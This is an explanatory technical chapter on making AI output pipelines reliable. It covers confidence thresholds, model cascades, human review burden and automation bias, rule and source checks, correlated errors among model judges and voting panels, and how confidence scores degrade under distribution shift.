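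The cascade cost about 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was slightly more accurate, because the cheaper models got some headlines right that GPT-4 got wrong. If every headline cost about the same to run through GPT-4, then GPT-4 handled at most about a fifth of them, and the cascade accepted the two cheaper models' answers for the rest. All three models are now obsolete. The headlines were also short and simple, so the saving would probably be smaller for a product with harder inputs.

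ChatGPT has had a similar feature since April 2026. According to OpenAI, it replies faster to common factual questions if a high-confidence answer is ready, and otherwise responds in the usual way.

A cascade makes difficult cases slower because they wait for both models. It also sends the large model the inputs that the small model handled badly, so the large model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on these cases. A team has to measure the large model on withheld cases. No model will get some of them right, such as the letter that omits the jaw pain.

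### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

A router chooses a model based only on the input, before any model has answered. OpenAI has used one for conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, regardless of the model's confidence. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had found in testing that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

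Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched models for one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked (quoted in Willison 2025). Many paying subscribers objected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the switching off and often could not tell when it happened.

According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), by October ChatGPT was instead sending these messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to provide help sooner if the user had chosen the automatic setting or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI had just updated its default model to respond better to distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%.

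In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The switching had raised the use of reasoning models among free users from under 1% to 7%, but OpenAI said that these users preferred the ordinary chat, according to The Decoder. The change also removed the special handling of distress, which OpenAI justified by citing the better safety scores of its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant. Subscribers to the more expensive plans kept automatic switching, and since March 2026 they have been able to turn it on or off.

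OpenAI now emphasizes training the default model itself. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a model trained to notice warning signs that build up over a conversation. A separate model writes short notes about serious warning signs, and ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. The announcement does not mention routing conversations to another model, so it is unclear whether this still happens when paying users show distress.

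In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so readers can't tell from these figures how often the model still responds badly. Training the default model has a clear advantage over routing to a second model because it doesn't depend on a router recognising the distress. The drawback is that there is then no second model as a backup.

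### How much people have to check

The usual last resort is to send the output to a person, which is often the most expensive option. For example, some of the agent teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed send low-scoring responses to experts. The cost depends on the review burden, which is the share of outputs that a person has to check for the product to meet its error target.

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured this burden for six tasks from financial services, such as extracting fees from fund documents and reconciling account balances. Four models did each task in three setups, for a total of 72 configurations. In the first setup, the model only did the task. In the second, it also cited a source passage and stated its confidence for each item. The third added another pass, in which the model compared its output with the source and corrected it.

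The target was for no more than 1% of items to still be wrong after review. Ahuja chose each threshold on half the cases and applied it to the other half, as a company would when moving from a trial to daily use. For comparison, Ahuja also calculated the smallest burden that would have met the target for someone who already knew where the errors were.

| Setup | Items right | AUROC of confidence | Share to review | Share with hindsight | Target held |
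|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | No score | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 |
| Sources and confidence | 94.8% | 0.63 | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 |
| Added self-check | 94.8% | 0.65 | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 |

Without a confidence score, reviewers can't tell which items to skip, so the plain setup requires them to check every one. Stated confidence cut the review burden to 49%, even though it made the models no more accurate. The self-check took 2.3 times as long as the plain setup and reduced the burden only a little further. The self-check held the target in 16 of 20 configurations and stated confidence in 17, a difference too small to mean much, although Ahuja singles out the self-check as the setup that failed to hold the target.

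The paper also warns that hindsight understates the burden by a factor of about 2.7. That factor applies only to the plain setup, where the measured burden is 100% and the hindsight figure is 37.5%. The hindsight threshold has no practical use there because there is no score to set it on. With stated confidence, the gap is much smaller, with a measured burden of 49% and a hindsight figure of 40%. In the self-check setup, the measured burden is below the hindsight figure, probably because the chosen thresholds let too many errors through in some configurations.

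The 49% is an average over very different tasks. The models extracted every field correctly from the fund documents, so a reviewer could have skipped them all and still met the target. On reconciliation, they got only about 80% of items right. On summaries of real filings, their confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, hardly better than chance, so a low review burden would be hard to justify for that task.

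Ahuja, the study's only author, calls it a first measurement. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are cleaner than real ones, so a real firm would probably have to check more. Two models also lost marks for correct answers because one answer key was wrong.

Models with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its audits, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%.

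That is 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits for a model with slightly higher accuracy. The target was also modest, since it allows almost one audit in four to be wrong.

The benefit of having fewer outputs to check depends on how long each check takes. Comparing an extracted fee with the highlighted sentence in a document takes seconds, so a tool can save time even if someone checks every item. A nurse checking whether a referral is urgent has to read the letter, which is most of the original job.

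### How well people check

In these calculations, every reviewed error counts as corrected, so the plain setup in Ahuja's study, where people check everything, always meets the target. Real reviewers miss errors, partly because the model's answer influences them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82% of scans when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

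A nurse who opens a letter marked "routine, 0.84" may also be tempted to accept the label without checking it. The service could hide the label until the nurse has recorded a decision. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a hospital that adopts one should expect complaints.

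People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

Reading letters is a different task, so these percentages don't apply directly, but the effect matters for choosing a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 triples the number of letters the nurses review and reduces the share of wrong labels among them from a third to less than a fifth. The nurses then have more work and less reason to expect a mistake in any one letter.

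Long runs of false alarms have a similar effect. In a 2006 review of prescribing software, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts. Many of these overrides were justified because the alerts were irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who has dismissed dozens of irrelevant alerts in a day can easily dismiss an important one.

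*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These losses came mainly in decision tasks. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%.

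This is limited evidence against a review queue, because in most of the experiments people saw the AI's advice on every case and made every final decision. A threshold instead divides the work between the model and reviewers, and very few of the experiments tested a division made in advance. The meta-analysis also found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI. People are more likely to have that advantage on withheld cases, because those are the model's worst outputs if the score is useful. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, though, and people's advantage over current models is probably smaller.

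In the invented service, the 3,000 letters withheld at a threshold of 0.95 include 530 with wrong labels. If the nurses miss 10% of these, 53 wrong labels remain. Adding the 70 wrong labels among the accepted letters brings the total to 123 a day. If the nurses also wrongly changed 1% of the 2,470 correct labels, the total would rise to about 148.

The stricter threshold still prevents many errors. At 0.80, nurses with the same 10% miss rate would miss 33 of the 330 errors they review, which, added to the 270 accepted errors, makes 303. The heavier workload at 0.95 might make them miss more, but they would have to miss about 44% of the errors they review before the total reached 303.

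Imperfect review does change the best threshold, however. If nurses miss a share m of the errors, a review prevents only 1 − m of the expected harm, and the condition for accepting an output becomes

p > 1 − R / (E × (1 − m)).

With the earlier costs of 3 for a review and 50 for an error, the threshold falls from 0.94 to about 0.93 when nurses miss 10% of errors. If they missed half, it would fall to 0.88, because many reviews would no longer be worth their time.

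## Checking outputs against rules, sources and other models

At a threshold of 0.95, the invented letter service still accepts 70 wrong labels a day. The number that a cross-check catches depends largely on how much the check has in common with the model. They have very little in common if the check is a rule that a nurse wrote, and nearly everything if it is a second run of the same model.

### Format, range and consistency rules

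A format check tests whether an output has the form the rest of the product needs. Products often require a language model to return JSON, a text format with named fields that other programs can read. A schema lists the required fields and the kind of value each can hold. In the letter service, a schema that permits only "urgent" and "routine" would reject the label "fairly urgent".

An output can pass a schema check and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models whose outputs matched the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that forcing small models to follow a schema made more outputs valid, but more of the errors were then wrong answers in a valid format. Running the model again can repair broken JSON, but it does not fix wrong answers of this kind.

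Format checks can also reject correct answers. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project on testing AI agents, describes checkers that reject 4.0 when the expected answer is 4, or a recognisable value because its field name is capitalised differently. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) traced some rejections to limits on text length. When the researchers raised the limits and checked the same stored outputs again, those rejections disappeared. Developers can avoid many such false alarms by converting harmless variants to one form before the check.

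A range rule compares a value with fixed limits, and a consistency rule compares values with each other. For example, on an invoice, the items should add up to the total, and the invoice date should come before the due date (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*). Product code usually has to apply consistency rules after the model has finished, because a JSON schema can't express them.

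These rules don't depend on the model, but they only catch values that are impossible or contradictory. A rule might reject an age of 720 in a referral letter for suspected giant cell arteritis. It would miss a 72 misread as 27, even though the disease almost never affects people under 50. False alarms come from real exceptions that the rule's author forgot, such as a patient of 104 when the limit is 100, or an invoice with a discount.

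### Looking a value up in its source

If a model copies a value from a document, the product can search the document for it. Răduță and colleagues, who work for the software company FlowX.AI, describe the steps for invoices and insurance claims:

1. Search the document for an exact match.
2. If there is none, look for similar text and score how close it is.
3. Check whether the value stands next to the expected label, such as "Amount Due:".
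4. Combine the results into a score, and send documents with low scores to a person.

The search doesn't use a language model, so an invented amount fails it however confident the model that produced it was. The paper's case study uses made-up figures, so it doesn't show how many errors the method catches.

A search can show that a cited passage exists, but not that it supports the answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models that had no access to legal sources and found that only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. Some of the others did not exist, which a search of the statute book would reveal. The rest were real but did not answer the question, so the same search would miss the error.

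The letter service could require the model to quote the sentence that supports each label, then search the letter for that quote. This check can't detect what the model left out. For the patient with the headache, the model might quote "blood pressure is normal". That sentence is in the letter, so the check would pass even though the label "routine" is wrong.

False alarms arise when a scanned letter contains misread characters or the model writes a date in a different style. Accepting near matches reduces these false alarms but also lets some errors through, such as a dose of "15 mg" in place of "1.5 mg", which differs by only one character.

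### Running generated code against tests

When the output is a computer program, the product can test it by running it on an input and comparing the result with the right answer. This can reveal faults that are hard to see in the code, and the check is independent of the model if the right answers come from somewhere else. If the same model writes the program and the tests, both may contain the same mistake. To avoid this, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) took the expected results in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* from solutions that people had written.

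Tests can miss faults that affect few inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write 69 programs from one specification. Of these, 48 passed 200 random tests, but 21 of the 48 failed at least once in a million further tests. Many of the 21 failed on about 400 inputs in a million, and 200 random tests have only about an 8% chance of including such an input.

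A test raises a false alarm when it accepts only one of several valid outputs. Nogueira and colleagues dropped six problems from their study because they had more than one valid output.

### A second model

The labels on most referral letters can't be checked by looking up an answer or running a test. The service could instead have a second model label every accepted letter, and send a letter to a nurse if its two labels differ. With only two possible labels, the models agree whenever both are wrong, so this check misses those errors.

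Suppose the second model mislabels 6% of letters. If its errors are independent of the first model's, it also mislabels about 4 of the 70 letters that the first model confidently got wrong, and those errors go undetected. If it mislabels half of the 70, 35 errors go undetected. It will also dispute some correct labels. Accepted letters are mostly easy, so suppose it disputes 3% of the 6,930 correct ones, which adds about 208 reviews.

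| Share of the 70 errors that the second model repeats (invented figures) | Errors left | Errors caught | Right labels disputed | Letters to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4 | 66 | 208 | 274 |
| 50% | 35 | 35 | 208 | 243 |
| 96% | 67 | 3 | 208 | 211 |

With the earlier costs of 3 for a review and 50 for an error, and nurses who correct every error they review, the check lowers the total cost only if it catches at least 14 errors a day. The second model can therefore repeat up to 80% of the first model's confident errors and still be worth using. If it repeats 96% of them, the nurses read 211 letters to find three errors, compared with the two they would find in 211 accepted letters picked at random.

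*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The models graded material such as student essays and chatbot replies, and the researchers compared their grades with human ones. On the errors Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

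Rao and Callison-Burch also tried cascades that passed Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model. The cascades were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the shared errors may come from the human grades, since raters disagreed with each other and, on most of the material, worked from different instructions. But a product that uses one model to check another's confident answers can't assume that the two models' errors are independent.

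### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers relied on errors being independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the result that most versions return. A simpler form uses two programs and a safe fallback. In one Swedish railway system, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

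Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 tests with multiple failures.

Most of the shared faults were subtle mistakes in geometry or arithmetic. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so contact between classmates can't explain them.

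Rounding can also cause false alarms when a system compares the outputs of different programs. In an earlier trial of the same task, programs that calculated in a different order got slightly different results and seemed to have failed. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student the same function for comparing numbers.

Their result shows that a vote can be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, but they did not conclude that voting is useless, and they warned that the result came from a single application. Răduță and colleagues' claim that the share of errors escaping several checks is the product of the shares that each one misses also depends on independence. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if they miss errors independently, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

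### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public collections. Helm covers 71 models, and the HuggingFace collection covers 349. For each pair of models, they took only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

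On Helm, the average match rate was 60%, while random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the HuggingFace questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42% and the chance level was 13%.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show what share of the first model's errors the second repeats. In the letter service, the same measure would always be 100%, because each letter has only one possible wrong label. The relevant figure for the service is how often the second model is wrong when the first is, which can be measured only on letters whose correct labels are known.

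Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong option more often. More accurate models also did this, even when they came from different companies. A team that picks two leading models from different companies may therefore find that they share more errors than it expects.

Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. Less accurate models looked better than they were, because the judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. The judge also rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong itself, which made more accurate models look worse. Such rejections cause false alarms in a product that checks a strong model with a weaker one.

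### Panels of models

A panel has several models judge the same output and uses the majority's verdict. Its value depends on the correlation r between the judges' errors. If two judges are wrong on exactly the same items, r is 1, and if their errors are unrelated, r is 0. For n judges with an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Nine judges count as nine votes when r is 0 and as one vote when r is 1. As the panel grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r, so when r is 0.4, even a thousand judges count as no more than 2.5 votes.

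In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 votes. Groups of five were worth 1.96 votes on average.

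Kohli then tried to make the judges more independent. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness left the panel at 2.15 to 2.17 votes. When the judges reasoned step by step, the figure fell to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

People often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

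The Colombian law benchmark compared a larger panel of 15 models with its best member on 305 four-option questions. The table shows this result below those for Kohli's three sets of questions about sentences.

| Questions | Judges | Accuracy of the majority vote | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
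| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not from voting.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the group "knows" the answers. This is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

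Besides shared errors, another probable reason the vote lost to the best model is that weaker models could outvote it. The 15 models averaged about 75% accuracy. The vote was still more accurate than 11 of them, so it would have helped a team that did not know which model to choose. But a team with a few hundred labelled questions could have found a model more accurate than the vote and used it alone.

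### The same model asked again

Running the same model twice is the least independent check. A language model's answer can vary between runs, so a second run may catch a random slip but will rarely catch a misunderstanding that recurs. It also raises a false alarm whenever the first answer was right and the second is wrong.

Nogueira and colleagues measured the difference with programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. Taking the majority result of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share fell to 24%. Using different prompts had almost no effect.

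The groups from a single model were still more reliable overall (0.94) than the mixed groups (0.91), probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs in the single-model groups. Choosing a better model can matter more than mixing models.

A model can also judge its own answer, and some products use that judgment as a confidence score. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), using 37 open models and nine kinds of task. They compared the accuracy of the answers a checker accepted with the accuracy of all the answers. The gain was smallest when a model checked its own work and largest when it checked a model from another family. The more the two models' solutions resembled each other, the more wrong answers the checker accepted.

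Stronger reasoning models gained especially little from checking themselves, possibly because they already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but 1% to 2% of Llama 3's.

### When a second opinion helps

Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic than on factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku takes far less work than solving it, so a model can spot an error in a grid that it could not have filled in. To check a fact from memory, a model needs the same knowledge it would need to answer the question. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also found that models typically did better when picking the best of several answers than when producing one.

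The strongest evidence for voting comes from Ron and colleagues, who gave their AI agents the same missile task that Knight and Leveson had used. Two or more of the 48 resulting programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting still reduced failures, from 387 tests for the average program to 131 for the average group of three.

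Voting worked well against unusual faults. The worst program failed 10,469 tests, but no group of three programs failed more than 419. Voting could not remove the most common fault, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. About 32% of the groups still failed, and those groups failed an average of 416 tests each.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because this experiment compared the vote with an average program, whereas Kohli and Manrique and colleagues compared it with the best model. Twenty-seven of Ron and colleagues' 48 programs never failed, so no vote could improve on them. But all 48 had passed the same acceptance tests, so a team could not have known which to choose. A vote is most useful when the versions differ in quality and nobody can tell which is best.

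A second model can also help by challenging an answer instead of voting on it. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model defended its answer as a list of separate claims, while another challenged the weakest claim and then accepted or rejected the answer. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 77% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers unchanged, and 84.2% of those were right, compared with about 54% of the rest.

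With GPT-5.4 answering and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini checking, 97.6% of the accepted answers were right, but coverage was only 43%. Both checkers came from the same family as the model they checked, a kind of pairing Lu and colleagues found less useful. A possible explanation is that questioning a single claim takes less knowledge than judging a whole answer, though the experiment did not test this separately.

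The method depends on the checker's ability in the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions, accepted answers were right no more often than rejected ones for some weaker pairs of models, and less often for others. A team that moves a checker to a harder task has to measure its performance again.

Correlated judges are also more useful for deciding what to withhold than for choosing the answer. In Kohli's main test, the panel was wrong on 9.1% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 36.9% of the others. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the unanimous items, so full agreement is far weaker evidence than it seems. A product that accepted only unanimous verdicts would still cut its error rate from 28% to 9.1%, but it would have to withhold 68% of the items.

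## Errors that pass because the model is confident

In the invented letter service, a threshold of 0.95 withholds 530 of the day's 600 wrong labels. The other 70 pass because they score as high as the 6,930 right labels the service accepts. A stricter threshold would stop more of them but also withhold every right label below the new level, so no usable threshold can stop an error that scores above nearly all the right labels.

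Even a good confidence score lets many errors through. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and the network got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. With a threshold chosen to keep the error rate among accepted images below 5%, the system accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. So about 174 of the 708 errors, roughly a quarter, passed, even though the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

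### How far a real score falls short of a perfect one

A perfect score would rank every right output above every wrong one. If a model gets a share a of its outputs right and the product accepts a share c, the best possible accuracy among accepted outputs is

1 if c ≤ a, and a / c if c > a.

The letter service labels 94% of letters correctly, so if its confidence scores ranked every correct label above every wrong one, it could accept 90% of letters without error. With its actual scores, 3% of the letters accepted at that coverage are mislabeled. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call this difference the selective classification gap and trace it to five sources.

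| Source of the gap | Example (invented) | What can reduce it | Does calibration help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the task | The letter leaves out the jaw pain | More information or more careful labels | No |
| Limits of the model | The model can't connect symptoms described pages apart | A larger model or better training | No |
| Ranking error | A wrong "routine" label scores above many right ones | Averaging several models or training a verifier | Rarely |
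| Small samples | Nurses checked only 200 letters before the team set the threshold | More checked letters | No |
| Shift and incomplete training | Clinics start using a printed form | Training on the new letters | Not if the team calibrates on old letters |

Most calibration methods don't change how outputs rank by confidence, so they don't change which errors the product accepts at a given coverage. Temperature scaling can reorder outputs when there are three or more classes, but Rabanser and Papernot show that this requires an unusual combination of scores. In their tests on photographs of 100 kinds of object, it improved calibration and left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the outputs.

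They also describe how a team can check whether a better ranking of the outputs is possible, by training a second model to predict which of the first model's outputs are wrong. If its predictions are more accurate than the first model's own confidence, the confidence scores are missing information that the team could use. On the same photographs, the second model added much information to a single network's scores but little to the average of five networks' scores.

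The first two sources also affect language models. Rabanser and Papernot added up the gap over all coverages for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. For the 4-billion-parameter version, the total was 0.107 overall, 0.018 on the quarter of questions with the clearest answers and 0.316 on the quarter with the most disputed ones. Disputed questions may also be harder in other ways, so noise may not explain the whole difference. The 12-billion-parameter version had a smaller total gap, 0.082, and answered 74.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with 59.6% for the smaller version.

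The five sources are more useful as a checklist than as measurements. They overlap, since a larger model often ranks its outputs better too. The formula for the model's limits also behaves oddly with two classes, giving its highest value when a model correctly labels a case that is certain to be negative.

### When the inputs change

Rabanser and Papernot tested models under distribution shift using photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and heavy compression, at increasing severity. They also tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. The gap widened under both kinds of shift, and it grew as the damage got worse. The models made more mistakes, and their scores became less useful for identifying those mistakes.

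In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors had high confidence scores. They used 16 image models, half of them built for satellite and aerial pictures, to classify four sets of such pictures, both clean and with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur added at five levels. Accuracy averaged 84% on clean pictures, 34% under level-3 cloud and 15% under level-5 cloud.

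Across 15 of the models, an average of 9.9% of the test pictures met three conditions: the model's answer was wrong, its score was above 0.9, and the damage had moved the picture's internal representation (the numbers the network computes before it classifies) by more than the median amount. The total share of test pictures that the models got wrong with a score above 0.9 must be at least as large, because the 9.9% leaves out pictures whose representation moved less.

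The share was 14% for models trained on satellite and aerial pictures and 6% for models trained on ordinary photographs. The satellite models' representations changed less when the pictures were damaged, which may be why their scores stayed high. Lehmann and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because the models in the two groups also differ in size and design. One satellite model's representations changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all the models.

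Temperature scaling on clean pictures did not improve the satellite models' calibration under cloud. At cloud level 3, their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures. A team also could not have chosen a safe model by testing calibration on clean pictures, because the models' ranking there was almost unrelated to their ranking under cloud.

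The cloud and noise in this study were artificial, but moving a model to a new place can have a similar effect. In *ShadowTransfer*, Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri (2026) trained models to find shadows in aerial pictures of two US cities and tested them on a third. On pixels that were really in shadow, these models' confidence was much worse at separating right from wrong answers than that of models trained in the test city. This drop was 24 times smaller on background pixels. An average over all pixels would have partly hidden the problem, because the models still handled the background well.

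### What a threshold can still do under shift

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that withholding low-scoring outputs cannot prevent confident errors. Their main evidence is that withholding the lowest-scoring 10% of pictures raised accuracy less and less as damage to the pictures increased, until the gain reached zero. For a few models, withholding the 10% slightly reduced accuracy.

Part of that decline is arithmetic, because if only 15% of answers are right, withholding a tenth of them can raise accuracy to at most 16.7%, even with a perfect confidence score. The total gap from a perfect score, over all coverages, is a better guide. Random scores would give a total gap of about −a ln a, where a is the accuracy. The third and last columns below are rough because they use the average accuracy.

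| Pictures | Average accuracy | Most that withholding 10% could add | Total gap | Total gap with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9 points | 0.038 | 0.15 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 4 points | 0.187 | 0.37 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 2 points | 0.201 | 0.28 |

The scores removed about three-quarters of the gap that random scores would leave on clean pictures, about half at level 3, and a little under a third at level 5. Because the scores kept some of their ranking ability, a much stricter threshold would probably have lowered the error rate. But with 15% accuracy, it is more sensible to stop using the model on such pictures.

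Other work finds that thresholds can help under shift. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, cite five earlier papers in which withholding low-confidence answers improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Google's Gemini a third as many frames of each video, and a stricter threshold still produced fewer errors among the accepted answers. But Gemini's confidence fell only slightly with fewer frames, so a threshold set on the full videos would have accepted nearly as many answers as before.

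*SIEVES* (2026) uses a separate model to score the visual evidence for an answer. In a strict test, the paper sets one threshold on 3,695 answers from one model and applies it unchanged to five new sets of questions answered by another, OpenAI's o3. The scores remained useful in many settings, but the paper warns that this does not mean the error rate is controlled.

A threshold can reduce errors and still miss its target badly. Suppose 1,000 letters arrive on the new printed form and the invented service mislabels 200 of them. If it accepts 600 at a threshold of 0.95 and 60 of those are wrong, the error rate is 10% among accepted letters, compared with 20% among all letters. That is still ten times the 1% the hospital board had been told to expect.

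### Inputs unlike the training data

Some inputs belong to none of the classes that a model knows. Those very far from the training data usually get confidence scores close to 1, as Hein and colleagues proved for a common family of networks. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant only increases the distance at which it happens.

The proof relies on inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, where a pixel can't be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested real networks. One was trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, and they showed it pictures that belonged to none of them. The table gives its average score and the share of pictures that would pass a threshold set to accept 95% of its normal test photographs. It also covers a second network, which they trained to return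 low scores on noise.

| Pictures shown | Ordinary network: average score | Ordinary network: share accepted | Trained on noise: average score | Trained on noise: share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.80 | 78% | 0.26 | 12% |
| Photographs from 100 other classes | 0.76 | 72% | 0.76 | 71% |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 82% | 0.10 | 0% |

The ordinary network gave the foreign pictures lower scores than its own photographs, which averaged 0.95, but most still passed. The extra training dealt with noise completely and with house numbers fairly well, but it did almost nothing for photographs of other objects, which look much more like the training data. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class to the network and proves that this class dominates far from the training data,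 but the proof does not cover inputs close to that data.

A product can instead use a separate detector, which measures how unlike the training data an input is. Detectors are also less accurate on unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data. In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), a combination of two detectors had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.95 on images very different from the training data, but only 0.78 to 0.81 on similar ones. An AUROC of 0.80 means that the detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more familiar than a random familiar one about a fifth of the time. The combination did slightly better on similar images than any single detector in the comparison.

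A detector's performance also depends heavily on the network it works with. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that one well-known detector's AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across networks trained on the same large photograph collection. A team with no examples of unfamiliar inputs can't tell in advance how well the detector will work with its network.

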